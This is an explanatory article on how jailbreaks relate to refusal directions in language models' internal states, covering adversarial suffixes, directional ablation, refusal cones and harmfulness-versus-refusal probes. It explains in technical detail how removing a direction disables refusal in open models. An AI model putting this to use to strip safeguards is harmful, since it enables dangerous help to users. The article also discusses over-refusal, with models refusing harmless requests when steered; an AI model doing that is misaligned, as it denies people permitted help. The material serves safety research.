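# Jailbreak prompts as movements of a language model's internal states across a refusal boundary

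## Internal states, refusal and the claim that jailbreaks cross a boundary

Developers train chat models, which are large language models made for conversation, to refuse requests for dangerous help. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The boundary-crossing account explains jailbreaks in terms of the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. On this account, the states fall into two regions, one that leads to refusal and one that leads to compliance, and a successful jailbreak moves the state out of the refusal region. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a recent version, in which attacks "gradually steer the model's internal state from safe to unsafe regions".

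The account comes from interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. If it is right, a developer could measure, before the model responds, how close a prompt brings its internal states to the refusal boundary. The developer could also train the model to keep those states away from the boundary.

### From a request to the first word of a reply

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives "Where can I shoot a good photo?" as an example of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, "How do I shoot someone?" Software first splits the harmless request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then wraps them in a chat template, fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start.

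The model, a type of neural network called a transformer, replaces each token with a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, there are 32 layers and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of layer $l$ at token position $i$ as two additions, leaving out some details of normalisation and position:

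$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ as it enters the layer. The attention step (Attn) reads the vectors at that position and every earlier one and adds its result, so "photo" can affect what the model computes later in the prompt. The feed-forward step (MLP) reads position $i$ alone and adds its own result. Each layer adds to the running vector without overwriting it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, a view that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An internal state, or activation, is the vector at one layer and one position. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 660 of them, counting the vectors that enter the first layer.

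*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the parts of a transformer communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. Whatever separates a refusal from an answer must pass through the residual stream's vectors, so it makes sense to look for it there. But a single vector need not hold all of it. A later layer can still retrieve information from an earlier position, so a researcher who reads only one state at a middle layer may miss that information.

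Most studies read the model's internal state at the last position before the reply. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so this is the only one with access to the whole prompt. Arditi and colleagues use the template tokens that follow the request, which they call post-instruction tokens. These tokens are the same for every prompt, so differences between states at any one of them must come from the text before it.

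After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on another. The first few tokens often show whether the model is refusing, since refusals tend to use stock openings such as "I'm sorry". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses these openings to detect refusals early.

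### What refusal training does

After its first stage of training, a language model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then train it to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers mix ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, and adjust the model's weights to make each token of the target reply more probable. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compare this with training on written reasoning that justifies a safety decision, and with preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour one reply over another. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

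All of these methods act on what the model writes and, in their standard form, don't specify what its internal states should look like. Any orderly boundary among those states is therefore a by-product of training, and it is not guaranteed to be simple. Training can also cause over-refusal, as when a model refuses the question about photographs because of the word "shoot". Every defence against jailbreaks risks making over-refusal worse.

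The term "refusal boundary" already has a meaning in this field that doesn't involve internal states. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the line between requests to answer in full and requests to refuse outright, which OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT to learn. The paper's replacement for this training, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, multiplies a score for the reply's safety by a score for its helpfulness. The model can then answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse and suggest an alternative. An account with only a refusing region and a complying region fits such a model less well, because a cautious partial answer doesn't clearly belong to either.

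### Kinds of jailbreak

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines it more formally as taking a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforming it into another prompt. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's reply fulfils the original request.

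Some attackers append an adversarial suffix to the prompt, a string found by automated search that is often meaningless to human readers. Most suffix studies use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from 2023. GCG alters the suffix step by step, using the model's gradients to estimate which changes will make compliance more likely. Suffixes that GCG finds on one model can also work on others, including proprietary ones, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) notes.

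Ordinary users write rewordings and role-play prompts without using gradients. NIST groups these prompts by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes prompts that place many sample exchanges before the real request. These prompts draw on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt alone. Multi-turn jailbreaks spread the attempt over a conversation whose individual messages may look harmless.

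What it means for a jailbreak to "move" a state depends on the type of jailbreak. With a suffix, a researcher can run the same request with and without the added string and subtract one state from the other. A role-play prompt may share few words with the plain request, so the comparison mixes the effect of the jailbreak with other differences in topic, length and style. In a conversation, each turn creates a new last position, and the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt.

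Attackers also differ in their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and internal states, compute gradients and change the states directly. One with prompt-only (or black-box) access can only send text and read replies. Users of a commercial chat service have prompt-only access, while the company that runs it has white-box access to its own model. Outside researchers therefore mostly study internal states in models whose weights are public. Experiments that change these states directly are limited as evidence about prompts, because they can put a model into a state that no prompt would ever produce.

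### Attack success rate and its judge

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it gets the model to answer. The judge that determines whether a reply counts as an answer may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with written scoring instructions.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how replies are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the replies were. For one of the three models tested, 31 of 50 selected replies just translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but doesn't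 help an attacker either.

The number of tries also affects the measured success rate. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, with no improvement in the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two rates is meaningful only if both estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. Success is also harder to measure in multi-turn attacks because, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out, a model may refuse the final request after it has already supplied useful parts of the answer.

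Problems with judging replies also affect research on internal states. To draw a boundary between refusing and complying states, a researcher must first label each prompt by its outcome, using a judge's verdicts. If a lenient judge counts useless replies as compliance, the boundary shifts.

### Probes and projections

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal states. A linear probe, a common kind, multiplies each number in the state $x$ by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a constant $b$, and converts the total $w \cdot x + b$ into a probability. States whose total is zero get a probability of one half, and together they form a flat boundary. A state's signed distance from this boundary is its margin.

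A projection is a state's component along a chosen direction. If a state had just two numbers, $(3, 4)$, and the direction were $(1, 0)$, the projection would be 3. Directional ablation removes this component, leaving $(0, 4)$, while activation steering might add 2 to it, giving $(5, 4)$. The most important direction in this field is the refusal direction, which researchers usually derive from the difference between the average states on harmful and harmless prompts.

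*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses harmful prompts that the model refused as its probe's refusal examples, and harmless prompts as the other examples. Because harm and refusal occur together in this data, high accuracy does not show which of the two the probe detects. The model also may not use a property that a probe can detect. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes.

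### The account as five premises

The claim that jailbreaks cross a boundary is partly true by construction. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final vector at the last position, so some surface, possibly a very complicated one, must separate the final states that make a refusal likely from those that don't. Any rewording of a prompt that turns a likely refusal into a likely answer moves the final state across that surface. The claim is testable only if the surface is simple enough to measure, exists earlier in the model's computation, and holds for prompts that weren't used to find it.

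1. Whether the model refuses depends on a small part of its internal state. In the sharpest version, which Arditi and colleagues put in their title, that part is a single direction. The sharp version is in trouble if a probe that reads the whole state predicts refusal much better than any one direction does, a comparison that *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) makes. The looser version fails if the model keeps refusing after a researcher has erased the supposed part.

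2. Refusing and complying states are separated by a boundary that can be measured. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) describes a defence, Activation Boundary Defense, that relies on such a boundary. Heavy overlap between the two groups of states would count against the premise. So would a boundary that works for one collection of prompts and fails on the next, or that changes place with the method of fitting it.

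3. Successful jailbreaks move the state across the boundary. An early form appears in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024), where the movement runs from harmful prompts towards harmless ones. That is not obviously the same as movement into an "unsafe" region, so each study has to say what lies on the far side. Successful jailbreaks whose states stay on the refusing side would count against the premise, as would failed attempts that travel just as far. *JailbreakLens* (2024) checks layer by layer whether jailbreak prompts still read as harmful, but a state that reads as harmful contradicts the premise only if representing harm and refusing are the same thing inside the model.

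4. That movement is why the jailbreaks succeed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) takes this view, holding that jailbreaks "directly alter the model's internal safety-related activations". A researcher can test it by pushing a jailbroken state back across the boundary during a run. If the model still complies, something else is doing the work. The reverse test gives a plain harmful request the same displacement, and continued refusal would again count against the premise. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) raises the possibility that lowering the represented harmfulness of a request is only one route among several.

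5. Knowing the boundary helps to predict attacks and to harden models. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) relates projections onto a refusal axis to attack success rates, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, include internal activations among the signals that a monitor for misuse could draw on. The premise loses its point if distance from the boundary predicts no better than a classifier that simply reads the prompt. It also suffers if the defences fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, or if they work only by refusing many more harmless requests.

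The fifth premise could still be partly true if the fourth is false. A monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies jailbreaks, even a side effect of whatever makes the model comply. Training a model to keep its states on the refusing side requires more, because if the movement is only a side effect, an attacker can look for prompts that get the answer without the movement.

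## The refusal direction, and whether there is only one

The strongest version of the first premise is that refusal depends on a single direction among the model's internal states. Arditi and colleagues based this on tests of 13 open chat models, finding in each a direction that made the model refuse when they added it and comply when they removed it. Other researchers have since found several directions with these effects in the same model. Whether that refutes the premise depends on what it means for a direction to control a behaviour.

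### From two averages to a direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its internal states at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For a given layer $l$ and position $i$, they averaged the states within each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

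Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the state that prompt $t$ produces, and $D$ is a set of prompts. The result is the difference of means. Suppose states had only two numbers, averaging $(5, 5)$ on harmful instructions and $(2, 1)$ on harmless ones. The difference would be $d = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. Dividing $d$ by its length gives $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, a vector of length one that keeps only the direction.

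This calculation gives a candidate direction for every combination of layer and position. The researchers tried the candidates on a further 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour least. This selection matters because harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic and wording, and the averages include those differences too. A candidate that reflected only topic would be unlikely to be chosen.

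To induce refusal, they added the whole difference vector to the state. To suppress it, they used directional ablation:

$$h' = h - r\,(r \cdot h)$$

Take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a state $h = (4, 2)$. The projection $r \cdot h$ is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4$. Subtracting $4r = (2.4, 3.2)$ from $h$ leaves $(1.6, -1.2)$, whose projection is zero. Adding $d = (3, 4)$ to $h$ instead gives $(7, 6)$, whose projection is 9.

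In the example, the average harmless state $(2, 1)$ has a projection of 2. Ablation sets the projection to zero, which is typical of neither group, so it does not simply make the state for a harmful request resemble the state for a harmless one. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at one layer, across all token positions, but ablated the direction at every layer and position, so that no part of the model could use it to pass information to a later part. If ablation stops refusal, then refusal depends on information carried along that direction at some point in the run, but this does not show that the decision is located in any single state.

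### Thirteen chat models

The 13 models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. When the researchers ablated the refusal direction, the models refused less often and produced unsafe replies. The researchers scored each reply twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a classifier that detects harmful content.

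Adding the direction had the opposite effect, making the models refuse 100 harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Adding the direction is therefore sufficient to produce refusals, and its presence is close to necessary, since few refusals remain without it.

The ablation otherwise left the models largely intact. After Arditi and colleagues built it into the weights of the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. TruthfulQA has questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may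 be part of the change in refusal and not a separate side effect.

One result in the same paper fits the single-direction claim less well. Developers often place a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, before the conversation. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% of 159 harmful requests when there was no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. The gap was just as large in the two bigger Llama-2 models. Qwen 7B, whose default system prompt is minimal, answered 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it. A model may also be able to refuse because an instruction tells it to, by a route that removing the direction leaves open. But further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the content of the system prompt does not explain the whole difference between the two model families.

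"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes its result as an existence proof, not a study of how best to find such a direction. It also leaves open what the direction represents. A vector that separates harmful from harmless instructions could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal, and the model may represent harm and refusal separately.

### One suffix on one small model

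Arditi and colleagues also used the direction to study a jailbreak. They took one adversarial suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their models, and 128 harmful instructions that this model refuses. They ran each instruction alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. For each run, they computed the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the state at the last position. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

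The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions. The researchers then examined the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. Attention heads are the parallel units of an attention step, and each gives its own weights to earlier positions. With the adversarial suffix, these eight heads contributed much less, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix. A plausible mechanism is that the heads, which usually carry information about the harmful request to the end of the prompt, were carrying information from the suffix instead.

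The experiment shows that a suffix can suppress the refusal direction in a model's activations. The random suffixes show that not just any added text does this, and the 128 instructions show that the effect is not limited to one request. But the experiment tested only one suffix on one model, which is too little to show that suffixes in general work this way, a limitation Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also shows only that the drop accompanied compliance, not that it caused it.

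Arditi and colleagues note a contrasting result from 2023, in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if the studies measured different signals.

### Searching for directions

The difference of means yields one vector per layer and position, so a study that relies on it is unlikely to discover that refusal has several directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects. They started from a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, a procedure that makes many small adjustments, each of which brings the vector closer to a stated goal. The goal was a vector with two properties:

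- **Monotonic scaling.** The more of the direction one adds to the state, the more likely the model is to refuse.
- **Surgical ablation.** Removing the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse, and leaves its behaviour on harmless prompts as it was.

They tried this on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating the directions they found removed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-of-means direction, with fewer side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA with no intervention, 52.8 with the difference-of-means direction ablated and 56.7 with the optimised one ablated. Across seven models, the drop in score was on average 40% smaller with the optimised directions. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues measured on this test therefore probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

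The search also turned up whole regions of directions. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for sets of vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles to one another, such that every combination with non-negative weights has both properties:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The researchers call this region a refusal cone. With two vectors, it is a quarter of a plane, containing both vectors and everything between them. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would weaken refusal. The directions inside the cone have to work as well as those at its edges, which is a strict condition. To check it, the researchers drew 256 random directions from each cone and measured how much refusal each one removed.

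They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened faster in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, which they tested from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger models supported higher-dimensional cones. They suggest that this is because larger models have wider states, with 5,120 numbers in the largest of these models and 1,536 in the smallest. But larger models differ in many other ways too, so a comparison within one family can't isolate the effect of width.

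The cones are evidence against the claim that there is only one refusal direction, but they barely weaken the looser claim that refusal depends on a small part of the state, since five dimensions out of several thousand is still a small part.

### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Removing one of two orthogonal directions (directions at right angles) from a single state leaves the state's projection onto the other unchanged, but this doesn't establish that the two directions belong to separate mechanisms. For example, the vector $s = (0.8, -0.6)$ is orthogonal to $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Ablating $s$ from the earlier state $(4, 2)$ gives $(2.4, 3.2)$, and the projection onto $r$ is still 4.

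Removing $s$ can still reduce $r$ in later layers, because each layer computes something new from the whole state. A layer might read the component along $s$ and write its result along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference of means. When they ablated either direction on 128 harmful instructions, the other weakened in the later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Write $x^{(l)}$ for the state at layer $l$ in a normal run and $x^{(l)}_{-b}$ for the state when direction $b$ is ablated throughout. Directions $a$ and $b$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

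$$\cos(x^{(l)}, a) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-b}, a) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, b) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-a}, b)$$

In words, removing either direction does not change how strongly the state expresses the other.

A search with this added requirement still found several directions that removed refusal far better than random vectors, although each new one was generally weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-of-means direction. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way, which suggests that they are versions of the same direction, unlike the independent ones.

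The search has two possible limitations. Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference-of-means direction to help generate its example replies, and they acknowledge that aiming every search at the same replies may have limited how distinct the resulting mechanisms could be. Gradient descent may also find directions that affect refusal but along which prompts rarely move the state.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

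Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six categories concern safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four have little to do with safety: requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, and tasks beyond the model's capabilities. The last category is over-refusal.

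In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, at 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost at right angles. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a category's direction from fresh sets of prompts, the versions had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so small samples do not explain the differences between categories. The directions fell into two broad groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model can't properly fulfil.

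Different prompts will produce somewhat different averages even if refusal itself is always the same, so comparing the directions' geometry reveals little about whether there is more than one kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues therefore added each direction to the model's states and measured refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At high strength, nearly every direction made Gemma refuse almost everything, including harmless prompts. This agreement is not very informative, because directions that make a model refuse everything can't differ in which prompts they make it refuse.

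The results at lower strengths are more informative. At moderate strength, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed twice the strength to reach 100% and 66%. The two directions have a similarity of only 0.41, yet they produce nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on Qwen 7B.

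The stated reason for refusing did change with the direction. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all the refusals they classified cited the model's own limits, such as being a text-based AI. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that the request was unclear, and the safety directions mostly produced appeals to law or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama 3 8B, where several non-safety directions also led mainly to safety language.

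Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them. When Joad and colleagues ablated a single direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma refused almost none of the requests in the hate speech and crime categories, but it still refused 34% to 45% in the four non-safety categories. They give the general range as about 30% to 50% and infer that these refusals rely on additional components. Llama and Qwen refused fewer requests in the incomplete category, at 11% and 15%. Those two figures are harder to interpret because the researchers chose test prompts that Gemma refused, and the other models may not have refused all of them before the ablation.

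Another, simpler possible explanation for the remaining refusals is that the model can't do the task. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, however willing it is to comply, and an accurate statement of that limitation would count as a refusal here. The automatic judge agreed with the human annotators on 96.3% of the replies they had labeled unanimously. But the annotators disagreed with each other on about 11% of replies, often ones that asked for clarification or stated a limitation before offering partial help, and such replies are likely to be common in these four categories.

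The 11 directions were also poor at removing refusal outside their own category. In Gemma, ablating any one of them stopped at most 14.1% of refusals in a mixed set of harmful or otherwise unanswerable requests, even though adding any one of them caused refusals almost everywhere. A direction computed from all the categories together did better, which Joad and colleagues take as evidence of a common core. The size of the improvement is unclear, because their main results give 81.1% for Gemma but their appendix reports an average of 45.8% over five such mixtures.

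### Shared and specific features

To look for the common core, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, has its own direction $d_j$. The network assigns a strength $z_j$ to every feature, with most strengths equal to zero, so that the state is approximately

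$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_k d_k$$

up to a constant term. Researchers hope that single features will be easier to interpret than whole states. The dictionaries for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer.

For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. They then averaged the directions of the top ten and added the result to the model's states. These ten features were enough to raise refusal and over-refusal together, much as the differences of means had. Randomly chosen features had weaker and less regular effects.

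In each of the three layers examined, all 11 categories shared between 878 and 893 of their top thousand features. A minority of features were specific to one or a few categories, such as those that responded to requests for harassment or to requests involving unsupported media. Joad and colleagues conclude that the 11 directions combine a shared set of features in different ways, along with some features that shape the refusal's wording and stated reason.

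The overlap is probably less impressive than the counts suggest. A list of a thousand features can include some that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones, and 10 of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. The labels are also uncertain. A language model named the features from the prompts that activated them most, and it gave one feature a label about harmful public messages in the combined data but a label about unsupported media in another subset. The feature may respond to something the two have in common, or the labels may be unreliable.

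### Counting the dimensions of control

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions a researcher needs to steer refusal. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control over it improves as the number of directions rises from one to $t$ and then stops improving. The test covers both adding directions to the model's internal states and ablating them, and a reply counts as a success only if it remains coherent.

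They compared two kinds of refusal in two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first was refusal of harmful requests, which a single direction could steer in both models. Adding more directions helped little, and different extraction methods found distinct directions that each worked about equally well. The second was refusal of harmless requests, such as one to compare nuclear fission and fusion, when an instruction told the model to refuse everything. Even five directions did not control this reliably. Ablation left the refusals in place in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent. The directions for harmful requests hardly affected these refusals either, which fits the puzzling result with system prompts in Llama-2.

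The comparison is not quite even, because Wang and colleagues found the directions for harmful requests by comparing prompts, but found those for ordinary refusal by comparing texts that already included a refusing or agreeing reply. The directions for ordinary refusal may therefore reflect what a written refusal looks like rather than what leads to one. Five such directions failed, but a better method might still find a single one that works.

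Over-refusal may also involve more dimensions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that substantially more components are needed to account for 80% of the variation in states on over-refused requests than on refused harmful ones. But harmless requests that contain alarming words cover many topics, and topic alone could produce the extra variation even if one direction controlled the refusals.

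### Reasoning models and newer releases

Most of these experiments used models that begin their reply immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, so there are many more positions at which a refusal could be determined. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each model generated several chains of thought for the same prompt, and several replies were sampled from each chain. A judge scored each reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

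Fixing the chain of thought made the outcome more consistent in all four models. It would have made no difference if the outcome were already settled by the end of the prompt, so for such models, a state read at that point can't contain the whole decision. In a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the average standard deviation of the scores for a prompt fell from 0.212 to 0.108. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

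Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for refusal directions, using states from either the end of the prompt or the chain of thought. They compared refused with answered requests, all of them harmful or borderline, which isolates refusal better than comparing harmful with harmless prompts. Ablating the directions increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in the models without reasoning. It also typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. Part of the difference between the two kinds of model may come from the changed method, since nobody tested both with the same procedure. Still, the clean separation between refusal and other abilities that Arditi and colleagues reported does not seem to hold in the reasoning models.

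Evidence is mixed on whether refusals are harder to remove from the most recent open models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested direction-based removal on five pairs of older and newer releases, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Afterward, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher, so a newer model's refusals are not necessarily harder to remove this way. Comparable experiments are missing for the leading proprietary models, whose weights are not public.

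### How one control can have many directions

An invented example shows how the two sets of findings can both be true. Suppose a model's state is a pair of numbers, and the model refuses whenever their sum exceeds 4. The state $(3, 3)$ has a sum of 6, so the model refuses. Ablating the direction $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 3)$, with a sum of 3, and the model complies. Ablating $(0, 1)$ has the same effect. Adding 3 along either direction to a harmless state such as $(1, 1)$ raises the sum to 5 and causes a refusal.

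The two directions are at right angles, but both pass the tests that Arditi and colleagues used, as does every direction between them. Together these directions form a two-dimensional refusal cone. Yet the model's refusal depends only on the sum of the two numbers. If separate earlier computations produced those numbers, the two directions would also be independent of each other, and removing both would lower the sum further than removing either one. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Cones and independent directions therefore show that several things contribute to refusal, but refusal could still depend on a single quantity.

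Real models are more complicated, and the example proves only that the findings are compatible. The first premise holds up fairly well as a claim about what a researcher can do, since one well-chosen direction is usually enough to switch refusals of plainly harmful requests on or off in chat models that reply at once. It fails as a claim that refusal has only one direction, or that every refusal uses the same one. The strongest evidence against that claim is that some refusals remain after ablation, particularly those that follow from an instruction. The number of directions is weaker evidence.

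The looser premise that refusal depends on a small part of the model's internal state still holds for harmful requests, since five dimensions are few compared with thousands. For refusals on other grounds, and for models that reason before replying, nobody has yet identified a small part whose removal reliably ends refusal without disrupting the model's other behavior.

If a single quantity decides whether the model refuses, every successful jailbreak must lower that quantity, whichever contributor the jailbreak acts on. But the usual difference-of-means direction may not match it. In the example, a prompt that changed the state from $(3, 3)$ to $(3, 0)$ would end the refusal, but a researcher who tracked only the first number would see no change.

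## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model may answer a harmful request because its internal states don't mark the request as harmful, or it may answer even though they do. The difference-of-means direction can't easily distinguish these cases. Anyone who claims that jailbreaks cross a boundary therefore needs to specify whether that boundary separates harmful requests from harmless ones or refusing from answering.

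### One calculation at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that harmfulness and refusal have different boundaries. Harmfulness is easiest to read at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens that close the user's turn. The researchers chose these positions because models refused harmful instructions much less often when the closing template tokens were missing, which suggests that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

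They sorted requests without jailbreaks by harmfulness and by whether the model refused. The internal states for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones formed two reference clusters at each position. The model's mistakes were informative because they separated harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, this pattern reversed, and the states grouped by whether the model then refused or answered.

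The harmfulness direction is the difference between the model's average states on harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But low similarity alone doesn't show that they have different functions.

### Reversing the meaning of a refusal

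Adding either direction to the states for a harmless instruction makes the model refuse it, so refusal rates can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a reply inversion task. After the instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and it was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. If the model represents a request as harmful, it should answer with a word of agreement.

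For a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request the model answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because a direction that merely promoted refusing words could not have produced "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. If that direction promotes words like "No", the model will output "No" whether or not its assessment of the request has changed.

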